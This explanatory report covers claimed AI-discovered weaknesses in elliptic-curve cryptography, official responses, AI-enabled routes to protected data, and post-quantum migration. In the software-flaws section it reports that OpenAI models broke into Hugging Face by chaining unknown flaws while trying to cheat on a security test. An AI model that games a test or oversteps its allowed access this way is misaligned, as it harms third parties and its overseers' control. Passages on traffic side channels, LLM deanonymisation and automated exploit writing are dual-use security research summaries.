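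The second announcement was a joint statement by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement in support of a faster transition. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

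On 3 December Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, and the White House circulated it with a message from the director of national intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as a coordinated attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, declared the specialised curve BN254 insecure.

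### Confirmed facts and anonymous reports

The companies' joint statement is the best evidence available, because the companies have seen the results. They say the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics", so correcting a programming error will not remove them. They also say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders cannot check these assurances, and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose. However, both companies are acting on them by moving up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. This timing suggests a serious problem that they do not expect attackers to exploit within weeks.

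NIST's statement of 3 December is less informative than it appears. The agency expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this research appears to be the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures. NIST named no affected algorithm.

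The anonymous claims in the Times go further but have less support. Some sources said the attack was more than theoretical and needed no quantum computer. According to Stone, only one source said the attack appeared limited to a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann presents that limit as the newspaper's own finding, which makes the most reassuring detail look better supported than it is. The Times could not determine how severe the weakness was.

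"Weaker version" is also ambiguous. It could mean 256-bit curves rather than 384-bit ones, older curves with even shorter keys, or a family of curves with extra structure that an attacker can exploit.

### The inference about 256-bit curves

Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, published his reading of the NSA's advisory on the day it appeared. He argued that a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat by itself, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it, and the NSA mentioned no advance in building one. He concluded that the attack runs on conventional computers. The Times's sources later said the same.

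He then looked at which methods the NSA flagged. The advisory tells organisations to look for algorithms that are on neither of the NSA's approved lists, CNSA 1.0 from 2015 and its post-quantum successor, CNSA 2.0. The table compares how the NSA treats each method, as Valsorda quotes it, with the method's security level against published attacks.

| Method | Security level | Treatment in the advisory |
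|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 128 bits | Flagged, since P-384 and P-521 are the only exempt curves |
| Ed25519, a signature scheme on Curve25519 | 128 bits | Flagged as a form of EdDSA |
| Pairing-based cryptography | Varies by curve | Flagged by name |
| P-384 | 192 bits | Accepted as a stopgap |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | 128 bits | Accepted as a stopgap |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 112 bits | Tolerated for some older systems |
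| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 128 bits or more | Recommended |

Against published attacks, P-256 is as strong as 3,072-bit RSA and stronger than 2,048-bit RSA, yet the NSA accepts both RSA sizes and flags P-256. Pairing-based cryptography, which some privacy tools use, also mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and P-384 might be safe for now.

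This step is doubtful because the NSA's preferences are much older than the discovery. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Adam Back, who objected that the agency's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015 and called the speculation "Chinese whispers". *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) shows that the mismatch with RSA also dates from the 2015 list, which required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. Wang suspects that the NSA already knew of a weakness. Whatever the reason, the agency would have flagged P-256 in December even if the AI companies had found something else.

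The other flagged methods are not conclusive either. Some, such as the old signature method DSA, were obsolete long ago. EdDSA's inclusion is weak evidence about the size of the vulnerable curves, because NIST's signature standard includes a version of it on a curve of about 448 bits as well as Ed25519. Flagging all of EdDSA makes sense if the NSA was listing whatever it had never approved.

The exceptions in the advisory are more informative than the list. The NSA probably does not believe that the new attack will soon threaten P-384 or RSA, since it recommended both as stopgaps. It also made an exception for old systems that need 2,048-bit RSA, but the passages Valsorda quotes contain no such exception for P-256, which is also common in old systems.

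The NSA also dropped its long-standing opposition to hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one. The most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519, a key exchange on Curve25519. Accepting it shows that the agency was in enough of a hurry to allow what people could deploy immediately. The NSA could accept this hybrid without trusting Curve25519, because an attacker would have to break both halves.

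#### Evidence from Google and from unnamed sources

An old list does not explain Google's decision as easily. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) cites "increased urgency" but names no attack. From March 2027, Chrome will reject certificates from authorities with P-256 keys but accept those from authorities with P-384 or RSA keys. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an affected authority, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026).

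Martin notes that Google may only be following the NSA's guidance, since the replacements Google recommends meet the 2015 standard. But that standard had excluded P-256 for eleven years, and Google left it in place all that time. The decision to remove P-256 from so much of the web within months suggests that something else changed.

Chrome's rule covers the authorities' keys but not, for now, the websites' own. A forger with an authority's key can impersonate almost any site, while a website's key works only for that site. Protecting the authorities first would make sense if breaking each key were expensive, because an attacker would target the most valuable ones. It would also be a sensible first stage of any large replacement, so the order is weak evidence about what breaking a key costs.

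The security writer Schneier was more direct, writing that "a reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that he did not know the details and that a break need not be practical. Even a drop in security from 128 bits to 120 would count as a break. His source may be one of the Times's sources, so the two accounts may not independently confirm each other.

#### A narrower explanation

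The Ethereum Foundation's warning about the curve BN254 raises the possibility that the weakness affects only specialised curves. The foundation said people should treat BN254 as insecure even against attackers without quantum computers. It also urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, to withdraw their funds (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

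BN254 belongs to the same family as BN256, the curve whose security rating cryptographers had already lowered. These curves support pairings, operations that convert a problem about points on the curve into one in an ordinary number system, where faster methods can solve it. Pairings provide no useful shortcut against P-256 or Curve25519, so a further advance on pairings would break BN254 without affecting them. Such an advance would also fit the Times's description of a weaker version of ECC that can be broken without a quantum computer.

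The foundation said that ordinary wallets "are not affected and need no action". Those wallets sign with secp256k1, a 256-bit curve that bitcoin also uses, so an attack on every 256-bit curve would contradict that advice if it took little computing power, but might not if it took a lot. The narrower explanation does not account for Google's move against P-256 or for what Schneier heard. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether BN254 is among the systems they found to be weak, but they wrote of "weaknesses" in the plural, so there may be more than one problem.

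### How the experts read the warning

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, gave the broadest warning. In posts collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His inclusion of RSA is hard to reconcile with the NSA's advice to use RSA as a stopgap, and with the Financial Times claim, cited by Wang, that the discovery does not affect RSA.

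Prince may have meant only that organisations should replace both, since a large quantum computer would break either. He also said he could not share all the details, and a broad warning would avoid revealing which method was weak. His briefing makes him a good source on how serious the problem is, but his posts are poor evidence that RSA has a new flaw.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the government's words. In Soghoian's summary, Joyce saw a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. This is more compatible with Prince's call for urgency than their tones suggest, because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes so long that starting can be urgent even when no attack is imminent.

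Officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. He said there was "no immediate threat" and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

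Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. That fairly described the public record on 3 December, but little can be inferred from it about the secret findings, because the companies had withheld the evidence that would settle the question. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have agreed to keep them secret, so the silence of leading cryptographers is no more informative.

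### A significant threat that is not immediate and widespread

The NSA's two descriptions sounded contradictory because they covered different things. The "significant threat" in its press release is the combined danger from the new discoveries and future quantum computers. The agency addressed that release to people who protect military and intelligence information, some of which must stay secret for decades. The joint statement, written for a general audience, described only the AI advances.

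The joint statement also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Valsorda suggested that the attack might be barely practical, so that a few rich organisations could use it now and others could use it later if it improved. Anthropic and OpenAI went further three days later and denied any immediate threat "to the public", but that wording does not rule out a danger to a few exceptionally valuable targets.

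Suppose, for example, that the number of operations needed for a new attack on elliptic curves grew as the cube root of the number of possible secrets, instead of the square root. Breaking a P-256 key would then take about 2^85 operations, and the imaginary machine from the first section would need between one and two years. A P-384 key would still take 2^128 operations, which is far out of reach.

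A government might spend that much to read an adversary's diplomatic traffic or forge software updates, but no criminal would do it to empty a current account. The same attack would justify replacing P-256 quickly and keeping P-384 as a stopgap. There is no public evidence that the real attack works this way. The example shows only that the official statements are consistent with the advice about curves.

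### Cost, curves and reusable work

The most important unknown is the cost of breaking one key. Only a few intelligence agencies could use the attack at $100 million a key, but ordinary criminals could use it at $1,000. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said on 3 December that bitcoin's curve was no longer beyond doubt, but that holders of less than $10 million did not need to do anything for now. That threshold makes sense if each key costs millions of dollars to break. However, Drake called his numbers "speculative best guesses", and Stone notes that nobody has shown an attack on that curve.

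Outsiders also do not know which curves are vulnerable. An attack that works on every curve of a given size would affect P-256, Curve25519 and bitcoin's curve, while one that depends on a special structure might affect only one of them. This matters for messaging apps, many of which rely on Curve25519. Valsorda implicates Curve25519 because the NSA has not approved it, but Google's rule and Schneier's source concern only P-256.

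The third unknown is whether an attacker can reuse the work. In the older form of key agreement that uses remainders, most of the computation in an attack depends only on the public modulus, so an attacker can do that part once and then recover each further key that uses the same modulus with much less computation. The best published attack on ordinary elliptic curves allows far less reuse, so breaking a hundred keys takes about ten times as much computation as breaking one.

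All P-256 users share the same curve. If the new attack required one large computation for the curve and little for each key, an agency that spent two years on the large computation could then decrypt recorded connections in bulk, and forward secrecy would offer little protection. If each key required the full two years, the same agency could decrypt only about five connections in a decade.

If either company has a practical attack, it could prove this without publishing its method. Cryptographers could agree on a P-256 public key whose private key nobody knows, and the company could recover that private key. Anyone could check the answer in a fraction of a second. As of 8 December, neither company had published such a demonstration.

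## How can AI reach protected information without breaking encryption?

An attacker can read a message without breaking its encryption by reaching an unencrypted copy. The sender's phone holds the text in readable form before encrypting it, the recipient's phone displays it, and any server that processes it, such as a chatbot's, must decrypt it first. AI has made it easier to reach these readable copies through software flaws. It can also help an observer guess what encrypted traffic contains, work out who wrote an anonymous text, and read large collections of material already obtained. Moving to post-quantum cryptography would not prevent any of these methods.

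### Flaws in software

An intruder who controls a phone's operating system can read whatever the phone's owner can read, including end-to-end encrypted messages. Spies and police have relied for years on software flaws to gain this control, but finding a new flaw took weeks or months of a specialist's time.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, the model that later attacked HAWK, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure in which many copies of the model each examined a different file of a program and ran experiments on it, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found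 several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and would have let a stranger crash the machine over the internet.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. The ability came quickly, with general improvements in coding and reasoning. In a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

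#### Cryptographic libraries

Most programs leave encryption to a library, which is shared code that carries out methods such as AES. Mythos Preview found mistakes in several of the most popular libraries, in the code for TLS, SSH (which administrators use to log in to servers) and a common way of using AES. Some of the mistakes would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic, although the underlying mathematics was sound.

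One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the victim's device. Because the mistake was in the code, not the mathematics, wolfSSL's developers could patch it.

Other AI systems have found similar mistakes. Red Hat notes that a system from the company AISLE found several flaws in OpenSSL, another widely used library, in late 2025 and early 2026. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their company's AI tool found seven bugs in an experimental Cloudflare library. One arose because the code stored numbers with too little precision when handling an RSA key split among several holders. Another defeated a scheme's rules about who may decrypt what. Cloudflare has fixed all seven.

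#### Counts and severity

By 22 May, about 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects flagged 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

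OpenAI concentrated on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. On 4 November, it announced in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that one run of its AI pipeline had confirmed 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the pipeline also built a working attack for each flaw, at about $1,280 apiece. All 948 flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, so an outsider would first need to gain limited access by other means.

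Companies outside the United States also have AI models that can help find software flaws. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source software, according to TechSpot (2026).

Published counts of software flaws reflect this activity. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high-severity and critical flaws disclosed by 21 major software organisations in July 2026, roughly five times the highest monthly total before April. The Next Web (2026) reported that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws of all severities that month, up from 309 a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from greater interest in looking for bugs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have also been clearing backlogs of old reports.

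Each repair makes software safer, but people repair flaws more slowly than AI finds them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90-day limit, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck (2026), a security firm, counted only 27 patches for 1,611 AI-discovered flaws as of 21 July. That count is probably too low, because it appears to rely on a public ledger that Anthropic had stopped updating.

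A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was and many users are slow to install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them.

#### Evidence of actual harm

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, led by the US and UK, warned that AI models able to wreak havoc online were "months away", as CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reported. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 flaws that were first known to have been used by attackers in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same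 rate as for all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

We can learn little from the 1.3% figure about attackers who use AI themselves. Those 1,061 flaws are public because their finders reported them, whereas an intruder who found one with AI would keep it secret. VulnCheck also counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one victim or thousands.

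A 2026 study by the telecoms company Verizon attributed 31% of breaches to software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time, the World Internet Conference (2026) reported. Verizon said that AI was cutting the time attackers needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. VulnCheck measured a smaller drop, from 120 days to 80, in the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence that it had been used.

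Verizon's study came out in May, so the breaches it covers mostly predate Mythos Preview, and VulnCheck's figures end in June. Neither source can show whether attacks rose in the second half of the year, when more people had capable models.

In July, AI models carried out an intrusion without a human attacker. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

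### Patterns in encrypted traffic

A side channel is information that a system leaks through its observable behaviour, such as how long it takes to respond. Researchers have long used a device's power consumption, radio emissions or timing to recover secret keys, and machine learning has made these attacks more effective. Encrypted traffic also has side channels, because TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries.

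Chatbots leak more information than most services because they send their answers while still writing them, often one token at a time. Someone watching the encrypted traffic sees a sequence of packet sizes and pauses that depends on the words in the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that sequence reveals what the user asked about.

The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version to 28 language models 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained small machine-learning programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on versions of the question kept out of the training data.

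The researchers scored each attack on a scale that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the program flags). A perfect score is 100%. The best attack scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models. The lowest score, 71%, was for an Amazon model.

A real observer would have to find a few sensitive conversations among many ordinary ones, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the program would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms (100% precision at 20% recall). For eight of those models, it would catch half.

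These projections rest on a small test. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, where "100%" precision means that the program flagged none of them by mistake. If the true rate were one false alarm in 10,000, a test of that size would usually miss it. Precision at 20% recall would then fall to about 17%, meaning that about five of every six people flagged had not asked about money laundering. The leak itself is well established, but an authority that punished people based on one flagged conversation could make many mistakes.

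The experiment also covered only one topic and single questions. Longer conversations and more training data would probably help an observer, but the variety of real traffic would make the task harder.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences by October, while some others declined or did not reply. All the results above predate those fixes. One defence adds random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. It lowered the attack's score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, which the researchers thought was probably enough to make the current attack impractical. Sending dummy data also helps, but doubles or triples the traffic.

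Researchers have continued to find that encrypted traffic leaks information about how people use AI. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 conversations with ten models and 2,838 tasks carried out by groups of AI agents. From the encrypted traffic alone, an observer could infer which model someone was using, the general type of request and the kind of task the agents were doing.

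### Identifying anonymous writers

Encryption cannot hide text that its author has published. People who post under a pseudonym rely instead on the work it takes to connect scattered details, such as a job, a city and a hobby, to one person. Language models can now do much of that work.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent web access and a summary of each person's posts. It correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt took minutes and cost between $1 and $4, while the same work could take a human investigator hours.

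For larger groups, the researchers used models to extract revealing details from each person's posts, search for similar profiles and compare the closest candidates. The models also estimated how likely each match was to be correct, so an attacker could discard doubtful ones. The table gives results from both methods.

| Task | Sample | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 users | 67% | 90% |
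| Name scientists from redacted interviews | 33 interviews | 27% | 82% |
| Match LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 987 pages, about 89,000 accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' older and newer comments | 5,000 users, 10,000 candidates | About 33% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 users | 2.8% | 99% |

In the LinkedIn experiment, a method adapted from an older attack on film ratings found only 0.1% of the matches at 99% precision. Searching for similar profiles raised this to 4.4%, and having a model compare the candidates raised it to 45.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model's reasoning about details that a skilled person could also recognise.

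People who write more are much easier to recognise. The film experiment used only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the method recognised 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so recall would probably be lower for a careful whistleblower. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real targets. But everyone in the table's large experiments had a match among the candidates, and a real target might not. When the researchers calculated results for a case where only one person in 10,000 had a match, recall fell to about 9% at 90% precision.

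The test on the interviews is closer to a real attack, because Anthropic had redacted them to protect the scientists. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 correctly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully confirm them. Some kinds of text are also harder to de-anonymise. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court rulings.

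Academic peer review faces a similar problem because reviewers often receive papers without the authors' names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the author from a few people a reviewer already had in mind. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Choosing from a few candidates is easier than finding one person among 89,000, but an employer who suspects one of a few employees of writing an anonymous complaint faces the same easier task.

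Websites can limit bulk copying of posts, and AI operators can look for customers who try to unmask people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that operators could block such attempts reliably, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Deleting old posts does not help if someone has already copied them.

### Reading intercepted and stolen material

Spies and thieves can often collect more than they can read. An agency may record calls in languages that few of its staff speak, and a thief may copy a company's whole email archive without knowing what is in it. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day, 220 days a year, reads about 20 million words annually, so an archive of a billion words would take about fifty years.

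Language models can transcribe calls, translate documents and pick out the few items worth a person's attention. This makes everything an attacker obtains more valuable, including material stolen years ago that nobody has had time to read.

The re-identification experiments give indirect evidence of how well this works. For the Reddit comparisons over time, Lermen and colleagues used a fast model to discard uninformative comments and a stronger one to condense each person's remaining comments, often hundreds, into a short list of facts. These lists were enough to recognise about a third of the users at 99% precision. But typed forum posts are easier to process than noisy phone calls, scanned documents or messages in which people speak in code, so models could do considerably worse on intercepted material.

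A model's mistakes matter less when it is used to sort messages than when it is used to accuse someone. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million messages are important, and that a model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 900 important messages and about 100,000 unimportant ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages would be important, so a flag would be almost worthless as evidence against the sender. But an analyst would have to read only about 1% of the original messages, and could use a more expensive model to reduce that number further.

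### Who can use each route

The routes differ in cost, in how many people they can reach and in what an attacker needs to begin.

| Route | Cost | Scale | Best placed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | About $1,280 for each Linux kernel flaw in OpenAI's run | Every unpatched device that the attacker can reach | AI operators, states and software makers |
| Traffic patterns | Low once traffic is available | Everyone on a monitored network, but mostly topics rather than words | Internet providers and governments |
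| Re-identification | $1 to $4 per profile | Anyone who has written enough in public | Almost anyone |
| Reading at scale | Grows with the amount of material | Whatever the attacker already holds | Intelligence agencies and large-scale data thieves |

Software flaws give the fullest access, since an intruder on a device can read complete messages and often steal keys. The $1,280 covers only the use of the model, and OpenAI had not released its model. For now, this favours the companies that build the strongest models and anyone they choose to share them with. Software makers also have an advantage because they can scan their code before selling it, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that they missed.

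Re-identification is the most widely available route because it needs only public text and models that anyone can pay to use. Traffic analysis can also run on modest computers, but few people can monitor a whole country's connections. Someone on a café's wireless network could monitor only the connections of people in the café.

An attacker can also combine these routes with codebreaking. If recovering one elliptic-curve key costs millions of dollars, an agency with years of recorded traffic cannot afford to decrypt most of it. The agency could use the size and timing of the traffic to help choose which sessions to decrypt, then use language models to read the results.

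## Can protection be replaced and tested faster than it fails?

Much of the web has already replaced its key agreement, but certificates, software signatures and the keys built into devices are years behind. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, 73% of the connections people made to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key agreement but still relied on older certificates to prove the website's identity. Breaking elliptic curves would not be enough to read recordings of those connections later, but it would still let a forger impersonate many of the websites.

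### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a test of whether an organisation has started migrating to new encryption early enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break its current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data is exposed. The last data sent under the old encryption, in year y, must stay secret until year x + y, but an adversary who has recorded it can read it from year z.

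Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 50 years and needs five years to migrate to new encryption. Suppose also that a manufacturer must keep each product plan secret for two years, until launch, and needs three years to migrate. The table shows how long the last item each sends under the old encryption would be readable while still sensitive, for three possible dates on which that encryption is broken.

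| | Secret for (x) | Migration (y) | Break in 15 years | Break in 4 years | Break in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | 50 years | 5 years | 40 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Product plan | 2 years | 3 years | Not exposed | 1 year | 2 years |

If the break is 15 years away, the manufacturer has plenty of time. If it is four years away, plans sent in the last year of the three-year migration become readable before launch, but finishing the migration in two years would protect them all. Four years is plausible even without AI codebreaking. Microsoft and other companies have warned that a quantum computer able to break public-key encryption might appear within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

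The hospital's records stay sensitive for so long that any recent ones an adversary has already copied would be exposed even if the hospital finished migrating today. Migrating faster still helps, because each year cut from the migration protects another year's worth of new records.

For most signatures x is close to zero, because a forgery can deceive only people who check it after the break. These signatures are at risk only if the break comes before migration is finished, so organisations could leave them until last while the main danger was a distant quantum computer. A weakness that needs no quantum computer may leave much less time. Devices that cannot change the key they trust are harder to protect. A car that will accept updates signed with the same key for 15 years is at risk from a break at any time in that period.

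The inequality uses a single date for when encryption is broken, but an expensive attack would threaten a foreign ministry well before it threatened a hospital that uses the same encryption.

### From inventory to replacement

The NSA's advisory of 2 December set out six actions, which gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists:

1. Find out where the organisation uses cryptography.
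2. Move TLS services to version 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, the keys that devices trust without further proof.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and the signatures on software.
5. Update software and firmware (the software built into devices) so that they can use PQC.
6. Decide what to do about systems that cannot be upgraded, and monitor for weak cryptography that remains in use.

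An inventory is difficult because most cryptography sits inside products the organisation bought. A useful one records which algorithm protects each flow of data, where the keys are and how long they last. *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026*, a post on the blog trackr.live, says that most government programmes still have only a spreadsheet. On 6 October the US Government Accountability Office reported that none of 24 major federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices and that there were gaps in their inventories, expertise, funding and test plans, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

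#### Hybrid key agreement

Key agreement comes first because nobody can protect a recording after an adversary has made it. Key agreement is also the easiest part to replace, because browsers and servers negotiate new keys for each connection, so updating the software at both ends is enough. The server needs TLS 1.3, because the internet's standards body has not added post-quantum methods to older versions.

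Most connections use a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, which Chrome, Edge, Firefox and the OpenSSL library support. The two sides carry out both exchanges and derive their session keys from both resulting secrets, so an attacker has to break both exchanges. In the common version, ML-KEM adds a 1,184-byte public key in one direction and a 1,088-byte ciphertext in the other, which is negligible for most web pages.

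In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid that paired Curve25519 with SIKE, a candidate that researchers later broke on a laptop. The break did not expose the test traffic, because Curve25519 still protected it. Today's hybrids may offer less protection if one half is broken. If Curve25519 is as weak as some experts infer, a hybrid that uses it depends mostly on ML-KEM. Pairing ML-KEM with P-384 instead would make the elliptic-curve half stronger.

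The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein had anticipated part of this problem. *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) announced NIST's draft timetable. Bernstein replied in November 2024 that he wanted NIST to phase out elliptic curves used alone much faster and to state clearly that combining them with PQC would remain acceptable. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's final report confirmed that products with hybrid key exchange can pass the government's validation tests.

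#### Certificates and signatures

Replacing certificates involves more parties. A certificate authority must create a post-quantum key, and makers of browsers and operating systems must add it to the list of keys their products trust, before the authority can issue useful certificates to websites. Devices must also eventually stop trusting the old keys.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 384 bytes for 3,072-bit RSA, according to slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes. Regenscheid warns that the extra size could cause significant problems where bandwidth is scarce, as in GPS signals and messages between vehicles.

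Web connections carry several signatures, so engineers have designed Merkle tree certificates to reduce the amount of data sent. An authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. Each website then sends the few hashes that link its certificate to the top, which the browser already has. For a million certificates, each website sends about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total, instead of a 2,420-byte signature. Cloudflare had planned to use these certificates for visitors' connections by mid-2027, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. In December it set a target of being ready to issue a new kind of website certificate by the end of March.

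Cloudflare has already added ML-DSA to the connections between its network and its customers' servers, as it announced in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*. Those connections are easier to change because Cloudflare controls one end and the customer controls the other.

#### Devices and the ability to swap algorithms

Many devices check whether firmware updates are genuine using a key fixed in the chip at the factory. An attacker who breaks that key can make a malicious update look authentic, and the device may have no way to install a replacement key. The NSA wants buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because devices bought without them could later need costly new hardware.

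Owners who can't replace such equipment can put a gateway in front of it and send its traffic through a post-quantum encrypted tunnel. The tunnel protects data between gateways, but not between the gateway and the device, and it doesn't stop the device from accepting a forged update that arrives by another route.

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without disrupting operations. In practice, it means selecting the algorithm through a setting instead of writing it into every program, and leaving spare memory and processing power for larger keys. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) applies the idea to hardware and infrastructure as well as software. But an attacker may be able to trick a system that supports several algorithms into using the weakest, so administrators have to switch off old options once nobody needs them.

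### Where migration stood in early December 2026

The next US deadline is 1 January 2027, when new purchases for national security systems must start using quantum-resistant algorithms, as Otto notes. The rest of those systems, including equipment already in use, have until 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

Civilian agencies follow a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which covers systems that the government classes as high-value or high-impact. The order defines PQC as methods designed to resist both quantum and conventional computers, so its purpose still includes protecting against a weakness that can be exploited without a quantum computer.

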